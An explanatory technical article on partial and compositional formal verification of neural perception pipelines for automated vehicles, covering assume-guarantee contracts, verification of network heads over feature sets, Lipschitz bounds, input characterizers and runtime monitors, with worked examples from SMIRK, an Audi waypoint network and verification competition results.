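# Partial and compositional verification of perception pipelines

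## The perception pipeline and what it means to verify part of it

A perception pipeline is the chain of sensors, neural networks and ordinary code that turns raw sensor data into the estimates a vehicle's planner or controller uses, such as where the lane runs, how far away the nearest pedestrian is and what colour the traffic light is. Formal verification means proving, usually with software, that a system meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. Testing covers only the inputs tried. The neural networks in a driving pipeline are usually too large to verify whole, so engineers prove a property of one part and then connect that proof to the rest of the vehicle. Most of this work concerns cars, though some of the key experiments were on aircraft taxiing and landing.

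### One camera frame, from pixels to brakes

Automatic emergency braking is a convenient example because its output is simple. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that its developers built for a driving simulator and warn against using in a real car. When the radar detects an object ahead, a short piece of code calculates the time to collision, assuming the car and the object keep their present motion. If that time is under four seconds, the code fetches the latest camera frame, 752 by 480 pixels, and passes it to YOLOv5s, a neural network that detects pedestrians. YOLOv5s is a small member of a widely used family of object detectors, with 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

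The large early part of such a network, the backbone, turns the image into features, which are numbers that encode edges, textures and eventually whole shapes. An image's feature vector is the list of neuron values at a chosen inner layer. A head, a small final part of the network, turns the features into one kind of output, here boxes with confidence scores. Several heads often share one backbone, since running separate networks takes more time and hardware. For example, version 2.5 of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, used a single YOLO-based network to detect both road users and lane lines.

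Ordinary code post-processes the detector's raw output by discarding low-confidence boxes (SMIRK's cutoff is 0.448) and merging duplicates. SMIRK then runs a second network that flags images unlike the training data, and applies common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians stay on the ground. It brakes only after these checks, and always at full power. SMIRK relies on its radar to track objects. Larger systems use a software tracker, which links detections from successive frames into one object with a position and a speed. In Autoware's *Reference implementation*, the published design of an open-source driving stack, detection feeds tracking, tracking feeds prediction, and the results go to the planner.

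When a car brakes, the next image its perception system receives changes, so perception, controller and vehicle dynamics form a closed loop. Not hitting a pedestrian is a property of that whole loop rather than of any single network.

Any claim about the loop must also state the conditions under which it applies. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions a system is designed for. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately small. It covers a rural single-lane asphalt road with clear markings, speeds of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic, clear daylight with the sun overhead, and at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or walks or runs in a straight line at under 15 km/h. Within this ODD, the developers require the detector to miss at most 7% of pedestrians closer than 50 metres and to locate pedestrians closer than 80 metres to within 50 centimetres.

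### The verification question

A verification problem is to determine whether the output N(x) of a network N meets a condition G for every input x in a set A. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest between verification tools that poses thousands of such problems, each with a time limit. The most common kind is local robustness, where A contains every image made by changing each pixel value of a given photograph by at most some small amount, and G requires the network's answer to stay the same.

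This is a long way from SMIRK's requirements. Nobody knows how to write "every image in the ODD that shows a pedestrian within 50 metres" as a formula over pixels. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, note that a colour camera of 1000 by 600 pixels has 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible images, and that researchers have no agreed formal definition of correctness for a network that classifies them. A correct detector output is also not quite the same as a correct braking decision. SMIRK's testers count a predicted box as a false positive if its overlap with the true box (shared area divided by combined area) is below 0.5. But braking would be right if the pedestrian in a box with an overlap of 0.3 were on a collision course.

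A verification method is sound if, under its stated assumptions, it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, with enough time and memory, it always produces either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in A whose output violates G. In practice, even complete methods often reach the time limit and return "unknown". A safety argument can still be valid if some results are "unknown", but not if it relies on a false proof.

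Verifiers prove properties by computing with sets of values. A verifier starts from a range for each pixel and works out, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each neuron can take. These ranges are over-approximations, meaning they may also include values that cannot occur. If every output in the over-approximation meets G, so does every real output.

Range arithmetic loses precision, even on a three-neuron network. Suppose the input x lies between −1 and 1, the first layer computes a = x + 2 and b = x + 1, and the output is y = a − b. The true output is always 1. Range arithmetic puts a in [1, 3] and b in [0, 2], and so y in [−1, 3], because it does not account for a and b rising and falling together. It therefore fails to prove that y is at least 0, although this is true. One remedy is to split the input range into [−1, 0] and [0, 1]. The same arithmetic then puts y in [0,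 2] for each half, which proves the property. Another is to carry linear formulas through the layers instead of ranges, which here gives y = 1 without splitting. The strongest tools in the 2026 contest combine both methods and run on graphics cards.

A verification algorithm can be sound on paper and still have bugs in its implementation. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples against the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, and one against the winner, α,β-CROWN. Rounding is also a problem, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic while the deployed network computes with finite precision.

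### Where whole-network proofs run out

Splitting cases and keeping bounds both take memory. In the worst case, every layer multiplies the number of cases the tool has to carry into the next, so memory use can grow exponentially with depth. Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* to motivate CoVeNN, their tool for verifying a network in pieces. They trained residual networks, which consist of repeated blocks of layers with a shortcut around each block, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. For each network size, they ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT on ten randomly generated robustness problems and recorded peak memory on a graphics card with 24 GB. Both tools handled networks of up to nine blocks but ran out of memory on larger ones.

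These networks are small. Neither tool finished a single problem on the 12-block version, which has 38 layers and 230,000 parameters. SMIRK's detector has about 30 times as many parameters, and its frames are far larger than the 12-block network's images.

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, however. In the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties posed for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of those properties let only one pixel vary, but others let all 150,528 input values vary. The number of neurons the input range leaves undecided probably matters more than the number of weights. The contest's object detection results are less encouraging. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 cases in the YOLO benchmark, which tests whether at least one box still reports the right object after a small disturbance. To make that possible, the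 benchmark's designers had replaced the original backbone with a much smaller one and shrunk the image to 52 by 52 pixels, under a hundredth of the pixels in a SMIRK frame.

Sometimes the property is false, and more memory would not help prove it. No tool proved the property for any of the contest's 45 traffic-sign problems, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them.

### The assume-guarantee rule

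The alternative to one large proof is several small ones that fit together. Write ⟨A, N₁, I⟩ for the statement "whenever the input of N₁ meets A, its output meets I". For two components in sequence, the rule is:

> If ⟨A, N₁, I⟩ and ⟨I, N₂, G⟩, then ⟨A, N₂ ∘ N₁, G⟩.

Here N₂ ∘ N₁ means running N₁ first and feeding its output to N₂. If an input satisfying A ensures that N₁'s output satisfies I, and an input satisfying I ensures that N₂'s output satisfies G, then an input satisfying A ensures that the final output satisfies G. A component's contract is its assumption about its inputs paired with its guarantee about its outputs. This method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, is more than forty years old and was applied to neural networks only later. The components can be layers of one network, or a network and a brake controller.

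The difficulty is choosing I. Duong and colleagues illustrate it with a toy network cut in two, where the input lies in a small box and the goal is to prove that the first output exceeds the second. Two neurons sit at the cut, and I limits their values. A quick over-approximation gives limits of ±5 and ±10. The first half provably stays within them, but they are too loose to prove the goal for the second half. Sampling some inputs and recording the neurons' values gives much tighter limits, ±2 and ±4. These are tight enough for the second proof, but the first fails because some inputs in the box push the neurons outside the sampled range. Both proofs succeed with limits of ±4 and ±7, and together they prove the goal for the whole network.

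Skipping the first proof, which is tempting when the first component is a large camera network, leaves the second proof dependent on an unproved assumption. Suppose a car approaches a standing pedestrian at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and can decelerate at 7.5 metres per second squared. Ignoring reaction delays, it needs 15 metres to stop. The controller brakes as soon as the estimated distance falls to 20 metres. Let I be "the estimate is within 2 metres of the truth". If I holds, the car starts braking with at least 18 metres left and stops at least 3 metres short of the pedestrian. But if a low sun makes the network overestimate the distance by 6 metres, the car starts braking with 14 metres left and reaches the pedestrian at about 14 km/h. The proof about the controller is still valid, but it does not cover this case because I is false.

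Păsăreanu and colleagues work through a similar case in which a car must stop within three seconds of a light turning red. The contract for the braking system and vehicle is easy to state: if the perception network outputs "red", speed reaches zero within three seconds. The weak point is the network's contract, which they propose to assemble from small regions around groups of similar training images, where a verifier has shown that the label cannot change within each region. The final guarantee then covers only images inside those regions.

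A driving loop complicates the rule because the controller's output affects the next image, so each component's guarantee becomes the other's assumption. Sound rules exist for such circular cases, but they need induction over time to show that safety up to one step implies safety at the next.

### Places to cut, and ways to cover what is left

The survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) divides a vehicle into sensor, perception network, controller and dynamics. Verification can split the system at any of the three boundaries between these components, or at a fourth kind of boundary, between stages inside perception.

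| Place of the cut | What crosses it | What a proof can then cover |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the network | A feature vector | The head, for a chosen set of feature vectors |
| Between modules | Boxes, lane points, tracks | A tracker or a geometric calculation |
| Between perception and control | An estimated state, such as distance | The closed loop, for every estimate within a stated error |
| Between the world and the camera | An image | Network and controller together, with a simpler model in place of the camera |

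Cutting late in the chain makes I easy to state, because any engineer can read a condition like "within 2 metres" but not one on the hundreds or thousands of unnamed numbers in a feature vector. But a late cut also leaves more of the pipeline unproved. Cutting at the camera helps by shrinking the input. One contest benchmark joins an aircraft-taxiing controller to a network that generates runway pictures from four numbers, and nine tools settled all 60 of its problems. Those proofs hold only for generated pictures. Whether a real camera's pictures fall among them is a separate question of conformance, which means that the real component behaves as its contract or model prescribes.

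The unproved side still needs support, which engineers can provide in three ways. One is to prove a coarse bound, such as the ±5 and ±10 in the toy network. A coarse bound holds for every permitted input, but it may be too loose for the next component to use.

They can also estimate the behaviour from data by comparing the network's outputs with known true states on a representative set of images. This gives an error range or a probability, which applies on the road only to the extent that the images resemble what the system sees there. Mitra and colleagues describe how to use this limit when designing an ODD. Designers start with a wide set of environmental conditions and check whether the measured errors are small enough for the safety proof. If they are not, the designers shrink the set and try again. The final set is an ODD supported by a safety argument. Researchers have used the procedure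 to find safe ranges of ambient light and sun angle for automated landing.

The remaining option is to check I while the vehicle drives, using a runtime monitor that raises an alarm when the condition fails. An alarm helps only if the vehicle can then do something safe. A monitor can also test only what it can compute, and it can't compute whether a distance estimate is within 2 metres of the truth because the vehicle doesn't know the true distance. Monitors therefore test proxies, such as whether the current image resembles the training data, and these can fail where they matter most. SMIRK's developers switched off their monitor for objects closer than 10 metres because its results at that range were highly unreliable.

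## Verifying the last layers over a set of feature values

The last few layers of a driving network are usually small enough to verify, even when the backbone before them is not. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2019) shows how to prove a property of those layers alone and what such a proof implies about camera images. The test case was a network that Audi developed as a standby system for automated cars. It computes the car's next waypoint and orientation from a camera image without first detecting vehicles and lane markings.

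One property they wanted to prove was that the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends to the right. A verifier cannot check this directly because "the road bends to the right", like SMIRK's requirements, is hard to write as a formula over pixels, and because a network of this kind can have millions of neurons.

### Cutting the network at a layer

Given an image x, the network's layers up to some layer l close to the output compute a feature vector f(x). The layers after l compute a function g, so the network's output is g(f(x)). Cheng and colleagues train a small classifier c on labelled images. It takes f(x) as input and outputs 1 if the road bends to the right. We assume for now that c is never wrong.

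The verifier receives only g, c and a set S of feature vectors. It searches S for a vector v with c(v) = 1 and a forbidden output g(v). The layers before l play no part in the search, however many there are. The first lemma takes S to be all real vectors of the right length:

> Lemma 1. If no real vector v has both c(v) = 1 and a forbidden output g(v), then no image of a right bend leads to a forbidden output.

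The proof is by contradiction. Every image x has a real feature vector f(x), so if an image of a right bend led to a forbidden output, its feature vector would be a v that the lemma rules out.

> Lemma 2. Let S contain f(x) for every image x. If no v in S has both c(v) = 1 and a forbidden output g(v), then no image of a right bend leads to a forbidden output.

The same argument works, because f(x) is now certain to lie in S. S may be an over-approximation, and the method is still sound.

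Both lemmas are instances of the assume-guarantee rule, where the condition at the cut is that the feature vector lies in S. The backbone trivially meets this condition when S contains all real vectors, but for any smaller S, someone must prove or assume that it does.

### What each feature set proves

A proof over all real vectors holds for any backbone, even an untrained one, as long as c is correct. It can therefore establish only what the last layers enforce by themselves, which includes few useful properties. If the final layer limits its output to between −30 and 30 degrees, Lemma 1 proves that the network never outputs 40 degrees. But if the output is a weighted sum of the features, every steering angle can come from some real vector, and only the condition c(v) = 1 can rule out any angle.

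Lemma 2 allows a smaller set, which a tool can compute by letting every pixel range from 0 to 1 and propagating these ranges through the backbone. A proof over this set covers every image the camera could deliver. However, the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, which makes the set imprecise. Even a perfectly precise set would include the features of random noise and blank frames. Cheng and colleagues report that verification from this starting point always produces counterexamples, and that experts reject them because the images look nothing like what a camera records in practice. A network that steers oddly on noise violates the property as stated, but that violation doesn't matter on a road.

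The starting set can also be much smaller than all images, but the result then covers only that smaller set. A proof about small changes to one photograph of a road, for example, does not cover photographs of the next bend. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) describes a method that starts from a local robustness problem and bounds the effect of the permitted pixel changes at the cut with a box (a lower and an upper limit for each neuron). It passes only the later layers to the solver, so that the problem fits onto special-purpose optimisation hardware that can hold only a limited number of yes-or-no variables. The method stays sound but loses completeness, because the box is an over-approximation. The main test networks classify handwritten digits and have 96 hidden neurons.

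Cheng and colleagues recommend a third set, S̃, fitted to data. Engineers run every training image through the backbone, record the feature vectors and build S̃ to contain them. S̃ leaves out most of the noise and is much smaller, so more proofs succeed. The proofs also cover more than a test would, because S̃ includes the space between the recorded vectors.

However, S̃ does not satisfy the condition of Lemma 2. Nobody has shown that f(x) lies in S̃ for an image outside the training data. The proof establishes only that, for any image whose feature vector lies in S̃ and which c classifies correctly, a right bend does not lead to a forbidden output. It is therefore conditional on every image from the road having a feature vector in S̃. Cheng and colleagues accept this condition, provided that a runtime monitor warns whenever a feature vector falls outside the set.

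### Boxes and differences

Whether a proof succeeds can depend on the shape of S̃. For example, suppose a network has two neurons at the cut, n1 and n2, and its steering output is n1 − n2. All training images show right bends, and steering values of 0.3 or more are forbidden. Three training images give the feature vectors (0.1, 0.2), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.9). Propagating every possible image through the backbone gives both neurons values between 0 and 4.

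| Feature set | Largest steering value | Result | Images covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All real vectors | Unlimited | Proof fails | All |
| Propagated from all images | 4 | Proof fails | All |
| Box of recorded minima and maxima | 0.7 | Proof fails | Those with features in the box |
| Same box, plus recorded difference | 0 | Proof succeeds | Those with features in this smaller set |

The box bounds n1 to [0.1, 0.9] and n2 to [0.2, 0.9] separately, so it includes the corner (0.9, 0.2), where steering is 0.7. No training image comes near that corner, because the two neurons rise and fall together.

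Recording the range of n2 − n1 as well fixes the problem. This difference is 0.1, 0.1 and 0 in the training vectors, so its range is [0, 0.1]. Adding this condition limits steering to between −0.1 and 0, and the property holds throughout the set. A monitor can also check the difference while driving. This would catch an image with features (0.9, 0.5), which lies inside the box but would produce a forbidden steering value of 0.4. A monitor that checks only minima and maxima would miss it.

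This example makes the method look especially effective because the recorded difference happens to be the steering output with its sign reversed. In a head with several layers, a recorded difference helps only as far as it excludes the combinations of values that make verification fail. Still, Cheng and colleagues found that minima and maxima alone were often not enough on the Audi network, so they sometimes also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, this adds 999 ranges to the original 1,000, whereas recording every pair would add 499,500. A single instruction computes all the neighbouring differences, so a monitor can check them on every frame. However, the order of neurons in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, so neighbouring neurons may not be the ones whose values vary together.

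Researchers who verify text classifiers face the same choice of shape. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, compare several shapes around the feature vectors of similar sentences. The tightest is the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. The computation it requires grows as p^(m/2) for p points in m dimensions, which is 10^200 for 10,000 points and 100 neurons. Zonotopes, which are sums of line segments, are practical to compute and fit better than boxes, but most leading verifiers do not accept them. They settled on boxes and rotated the axes to follow the directions in which the data vary most. In the steering example, rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes n2 − n1 one of them, up to scale, and a rotated box then proves the property without any extra condition. Casadio and colleagues also tried splitting the points into clusters with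 a box around each. For a driving network, this could put tunnel images and daylight images in separate boxes, so the proof would not have to cover everything between them.

A tight set may exclude images that differ only slightly from the training images. Every recorded minimum or maximum comes from some training image, so some training vectors lie exactly on the edge of S̃. In the steering example, all three vectors lie on the edge once the set also bounds n2 − n1, and a slightly brighter copy of any of the three images might fall outside. Engineers can widen the set as far as the proof allows. For example, letting n2 − n1 range over [−0.2, 0.3] still keeps steering at or below 0.2. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) widens the set systematically by computing bounds around each training image, so that sufficiently similar images provably stay inside.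 Casadio and colleagues observed the same trade-off in their text experiments, where smaller regions were easier to verify but contained fewer unseen sentences with the same meaning.

### The Audi waypoint network

Cheng and colleagues built S̃ for the Audi network from images of one segment of the German A9 motorway, taken in different weather and from different lanes. The layers after the cut contained only ReLU neurons and batch normalisation. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. After training, batch normalisation multiplies each value by a constant and adds another.

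Layers like these have an exact translation into a mixed-integer linear program, which is a list of linear inequalities in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Suppose a ReLU neuron has input z, output y, and known limits ℓ below zero and u above zero on its input. The standard translation introduces a variable a that is 0 or 1, and requires

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, and y ≤ z − ℓ(1 − a).

These constraints force y to equal z when a is 1 and to equal 0 when a is 0. The program also contains the inequalities that define S̃, the requirement that the classifier reports a right bend, and the forbidden steering range. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the property holds for all of S̃. Any solution it finds includes a feature vector in S̃ that leads to forbidden steering. A tight S̃ also makes the search faster, because a neuron whose input is always positive or always negative over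 S̃ needs no 0-or-1 variable.

With this method, Cheng and colleagues proved, conditionally on S̃, that the network's steering output is never far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it is never straight ahead on a right bend. A safety engineer would arguably want the second property more, since a car that goes straight in a bend also leaves its lane.

They suspect that the main reason is a limitation of the network itself. They may be right, but the failed proof doesn't establish this, because S̃ probably contains feature vectors that no road image produces, and one of those may be what blocks the proof. A photograph of a right bend on which the network steers straight would confirm the limitation, but they do not report one. The two properties also differ in how much over-approximation they tolerate. Far-left steering is far from any correct answer on a right bend,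 so a loose S̃ is unlikely to affect the proof. On a very gentle bend, the correct answer is almost straight ahead, so a small over-approximation is enough to include straight steering among the possible outputs.

The study gives no layer sizes or solving times, so it shows that the method can prove something about an industrial network, but not how far the method scales. A follow-up, *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020), used a one-tenth-scale car that drives around a track using a camera. The verified part began after the convolution layers (the image-filtering layers that make up most of the backbone), and the feature set was a box bounded only by each neuron's minimum and maximum over the recorded data.

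### A small safety head on a shared backbone

The same procedure suits a network in which several heads share one backbone. Suppose engineers add a head solely to output a high braking score when something blocks the car's path. The head takes 256 features as input and has two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons each and one output. It has about 9,300 parameters, roughly 1/800 as many as SMIRK's detector.

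The engineers collect feature vectors from images in the ODD, fit S̃ around them and train a classifier to detect from the features whether there is an obstacle within stopping distance. The solver then searches S̃ for a vector for which the classifier detects an obstacle but the braking score is below the threshold. The head contributes at most 64 binary variables, so the problem is small by current standards. A backbone a hundred times larger would not make it harder, provided that the feature vector stayed the same length.

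A successful proof rules out failures in which an unusual combination of features within S̃ makes the head miss an obstacle that the features clearly represent. It cannot rule out failures in the backbone. Suppose the backbone computes the same feature vector for an empty road and for the same road with a pedestrian in dark clothing. The braking score is then the same for both, and no other head on that backbone can distinguish them either. The proof doesn't cover this case, because the classifier takes the same vector as input and reports no obstacle, which excludes the vector from the solver's search. A monitor on S̃ wouldn't detect the failure either, because the feature vector of an empty road is ordinary.

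The proof depends only on the head, the classifier and S̃, so it remains valid after engineers retrain the backbone, as long as those three stay the same. They still have to run their data through the new backbone and check that the features fall inside S̃ and that the classifier gives the right answers. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* applied a related idea to a sequence of five networks, each tuned from the one before, and saved time by checking new versions against stored bounds.

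Few papers from 2025 and 2026 verify a head on a frozen backbone (one whose parameters no longer change), and the closest example concerns language rather than driving. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, verified classifiers that screen text for harmful content before it reaches a chatbot. They used three language models as backbones: BERT, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3.1-8B. Each head is a weighted sum of the features followed by a function that rises steadily from 0 to 1. Verifying such a head over a box takes no solver. The lowest score occurs at the corner where every feature with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every feature with a negative weight is at its upper limit, so a single calculation settles the matter. (The 0.7 in the steering example comes from the same reasoning, applied to the highest value.)

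Kezins and colleagues fitted rotated boxes around the features of 10,000 harmful texts and tried to prove that everything inside would score above the threshold. The proof failed for all three models, both with one large box and with several smaller ones. One reason is that some of the texts themselves scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below any of the thresholds, so no shape containing them could have passed. Driving engineers can make the same check before they start a solver. If one training image of a right bend already produces far-left steering, the proof will fail for any feature set that contains that image's features.

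Kezins and colleagues also measured how well a fitted set covers new data, which is rarely done. They built a single box from the features of 9,900 harmful texts and tested whether it contained the features of 100 others. It contained 83% of them for GPT-2 but only 23% for Llama-3.1-8B, although Llama was the best of the three models at distinguishing harmful texts from harmless ones. A proof over the Llama box would apply to fewer than a quarter of the inputs it was meant for. Engineers would have to measure whether the features of road images are less scattered for each backbone.

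*Which Directions Matter?* (2026) includes a small experiment with a linear classifier on the frozen features of ResNet-18, a common image backbone. Each task is to distinguish two classes of CIFAR photographs. An image is certified if its score is large enough that no change of size ε along any direction in a stored list can flip the classification. The directions are in feature space. An attack algorithm supplies the list, so the certificate covers those directions and mixtures of them, but not every change of size ε.

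### From a feature radius to an image radius

Results of this kind give a distance in feature space, which is hard to interpret. Suppose a verifier proves that a head's answer stays the same for every feature vector within r = 0.5 of f(x₀), where x₀ is a particular photograph. Which other photographs the proof covers depends on how far the features can move when the pixels change.

The Lipschitz constant of the backbone is the smallest number L for which

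‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x₀‖

for every pair of images, where ‖·‖ is the ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. If x is within r/L of x₀, then f(x) is within L · r/L = r of f(x₀), and the proof covers it. With L = 100, a feature radius of 0.5 guarantees an image radius of 0.5/100 = 0.005.

That distance is tiny. If colour values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, one step is about 0.0039, so changing one colour value of one pixel by one step keeps the image within the radius. Changing two values by one step each moves the image by 0.0055, which is outside the radius. If a pedestrian who fills 20 by 50 pixels steps aside and each of the 3,000 colour values there changes by 0.3, the image moves by about 16, more than 3,000 times the radius.

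The image changes that a given radius covers depend on how distance is measured. The definition in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) allows different distances for the input and the output. If image distance means the largest change in any single colour value, and L is still 100 on that measure, then a radius of 0.005 lets every value in the image change by one step, which nobody would notice either.

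A feature radius r is meaningless without L, because only the ratio r/L measures anything about images. Dividing the backbone's output by 100 and multiplying the head's first weights by 100 doesn't change what the network computes, but L falls from 100 to 1 and r falls from 0.5 to 0.005. The ratio stays at 0.005.

L is usually large or unknown. Computing it exactly is intractable for large networks, so researchers look for an upper bound, which is still safe to use in r/L. Luo and colleagues prove that the constant of two functions in sequence is at most the product of their constants, which gives the simplest bound. For a plain chain of 191 layers, as many as SMIRK's detector has, this bound is about 80 million even if each layer has a constant of only 1.1. The bound can also be far larger than the true constant. If one layer doubles only the first of two numbers and the next doubles only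 the second, each has a constant of 2 and the product is 4, but together they double both numbers, so the true constant is 2.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training can change Lipschitz bounds. Two small image classifiers were trained to the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 45%. The bound was 7,618.8 with ordinary training and 15.2 with limits on the weights. For backbones with those constants, a feature radius of 0.5 would become an image radius of about 0.00007 with ordinary training and 0.03 with weight limits, in the paper's rescaled distance. The network with the smaller bound also kept more of its accuracy under deliberate attack.

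Their results were much worse on larger networks. They trained transformers with 145 million parameters to predict internet text. Many recent vision backbones are also transformers. With a bound below 10, accuracy was 21%. Matching the ordinary model's 39.4% required a bound of 10 to the power of 264, which makes r/L effectively zero. The true sensitivity is probably far lower, since the largest value inside this network on a sample batch was only 160. Self-attention, the central operation in standard transformers, also has no finite Lipschitz constant unless the size of its inputs is limited.

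One response is to design the backbone for a small L from the start. Luo and colleagues describe layers with orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them. Such a layer has a constant of 1, as does a ReLU, so the feature radius doesn't shrink when it is translated back to the image through a chain of them. In *LipShiFT*, Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025) built a vision transformer variant with a computable upper bound on L and trained it on standard image classification datasets. However, this approach requires training a new backbone, and people usually verify only the head because the backbone already exists.

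*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) does not change the backbone's weights. Smoothing methods feed a network many noisy copies of the same image and average the results. This average changes only slowly as the image changes, which limits how far the features can move, so L is not needed. The experiments put a single-layer classification head on frozen vision backbones and certify its predictions on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In a vehicle, smoothing would require running the backbone many times for each camera frame. The guarantee also holds only with high probability, because the average is estimated from samples.

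## Stating in feature space what an image shows

To prove that a network never steers far left on a right bend, a verifier has to pick out the images that show right bends. Nobody has a formula over pixels that does this, so the verifier needs another way. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) describes the same obstacle for stop signs. A formula would have to capture every position, shape and orientation in which a stop sign can appear, and anyone who had such a formula could turn it into a detection program and wouldn't need a neural network.

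Local robustness avoids the problem because it needs only a photograph and a permitted change. That is partly why research still centres on it, a focus that *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) criticises. VNN-LIB, the standard language for writing verifier queries, was developed around such properties. The new version in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) can express richer ones, but it doesn't supply a definition of a bend. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety requirements concern objects and their relations in space and time. Someone has to connect these to the numbers inside a network. Researchers have used a second learned model as the definition, so that model's mistakes carry over into the proof.

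### A classifier as the definition of a bend

Cheng and colleagues call their small classifier c an input property characterizer. The solver searches c together with the output layers. The classifier must give the right answer for the feature vector f(x) of every training image x.

The solver proves a property of feature vectors v with c(v) = 1. To turn this into a statement about images of right bends, Cheng and colleagues assume perfect generalization, meaning that for every possible image x, c(f(x)) = 1 if and only if x shows a right bend. Taken literally, "every possible image" includes random noise, and it hardly makes sense to ask whether noise shows a right bend.

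The proof needs only one half of this assumption, that the classifier outputs 1 for every image of a right bend. If the classifier also outputs 1 for some straight roads, the proof has to cover those roads too. That makes the proof harder to complete but doesn't weaken its conclusion.

A perfect score on the training images is weak evidence of a perfect score on other images, so Cheng and colleagues also consider a classifier that makes mistakes. Each image falls into one of four cases, with probabilities α, β, γ and 1 − α − β − γ. This table uses an invented example in which 1% of images show a sharp right bend, the classifier misses a fifth of them, and it outputs 1 for 1% of all other images.

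| | Sharp right bend | No sharp right bend |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier outputs 1 | α = 0.008 | β = 0.0099 |
| Classifier outputs 0 | γ = 0.002 | 1 − α − β − γ = 0.9801 |

The proof covers the top row. The bottom right cell doesn't matter, because the property concerns only bends. The gap in the proof is γ, the images that show a bend but fall outside the cases the solver had to check.

### What a guarantee of 1 − γ is worth

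Cheng and colleagues conclude that the correctness claim holds with probability 1 − γ, provided the network steers acceptably on any training image of a bend that the classifier misses. In the example, the guaranteed probability is 99.8%.

This figure is correct as a share of all images, at most 0.2% of which can show a sharp right bend on which the network steers far left. But only 1% of images show a sharp right bend, so the guarantee allows the network to fail on up to γ/(α + γ) = 0.002/0.010 = 20% of those bends. A safety engineer needs this share of bends that the proof leaves out.

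The weakness is clearer if the classifier c always outputs 0. The solver then has nothing to search, so the proof succeeds immediately. Here γ is 0.01 and the guarantee is 99%, even though the proof covers no bends. The guarantee would be even higher if bends were rarer.

Engineers can estimate the share of missed bends by testing the classifier on new images of bends. If it misses none of n independent images, the true miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% of bends therefore takes about 300 images without a miss. Consecutive frames from one bend are not independent, so the test needs about 300 different bends.

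Lowering the threshold of the classifier c makes it miss fewer bends, but it also raises β, and the solver has to search more feature vectors. At the extreme, c always outputs 1, γ is zero, and the property becomes "the network never steers far left", which is false for any network that can handle a left bend.

The network doesn't necessarily steer badly on an image the classifier misses, but the two failures are probably correlated because the classifier and the output layers take the same features as input.

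Xie and colleagues avoid the shared features by training a separate network on the images themselves. Their property for stop signs is "if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate", where g is the separate network and f is the one under verification. They advise training g on different data, preferably with a different architecture, so that the two networks don't make the same errors, and suggest that regulators or certification bodies could supply such networks. The verifier must then analyse two complete networks, starting from the pixels. Their test networks classified traffic signs and handwritten digits in images much smaller than those from a driving camera.

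A condition on features can miss many relevant images, as happened with a related method, feature-guided analysis. This method fits a decision tree to the neuron values and extracts rules such as "if neuron 15 is at most 0.68 and neuron 9 is at most 0.34, a pedestrian is present". A solver can use such a rule directly because it consists of limits on single neurons. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025) quotes results from the method's original evaluation on YOLOv4-Tiny, a small object detector, with 4,000 driving images. The best rule for "pedestrian present" applied to only 35% of the test images that showed a pedestrian, so a proof conditional on that rule would not cover the other 65%. The best rule for "vehicle present" applied to 59% of the test images that showed a vehicle.

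Those figures are for one rule per property, and several rules together cover more images. Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis*, combined the ten rules that covered the most training images. On new images, coverage rose by 26 percentage points for handwritten digits and 31 for lymphoma tissue, while precision (the share of matching images that have the property) fell by less than one point. Nobody seems to have repeated this on driving images. In a proof, each extra rule would require one more query to the solver.

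### When the late layers have lost the information

The characterizer failed on some properties. When Cheng and colleagues trained one to recognise traffic in adjacent lanes from the late layers of the Audi network, it did little better than chance.

Cheng and colleagues explain this with information bottleneck theory, which holds that a network reducing a large input to a small output discards, layer by layer, whatever the output doesn't need. If training never required the Audi network's waypoint and orientation to depend on a car in the next lane, the late layers need not represent one. But they did not measure how much information each layer held, and a characterizer can also fail because it is too small or has too little training data. A failed characterizer therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the information is missing.

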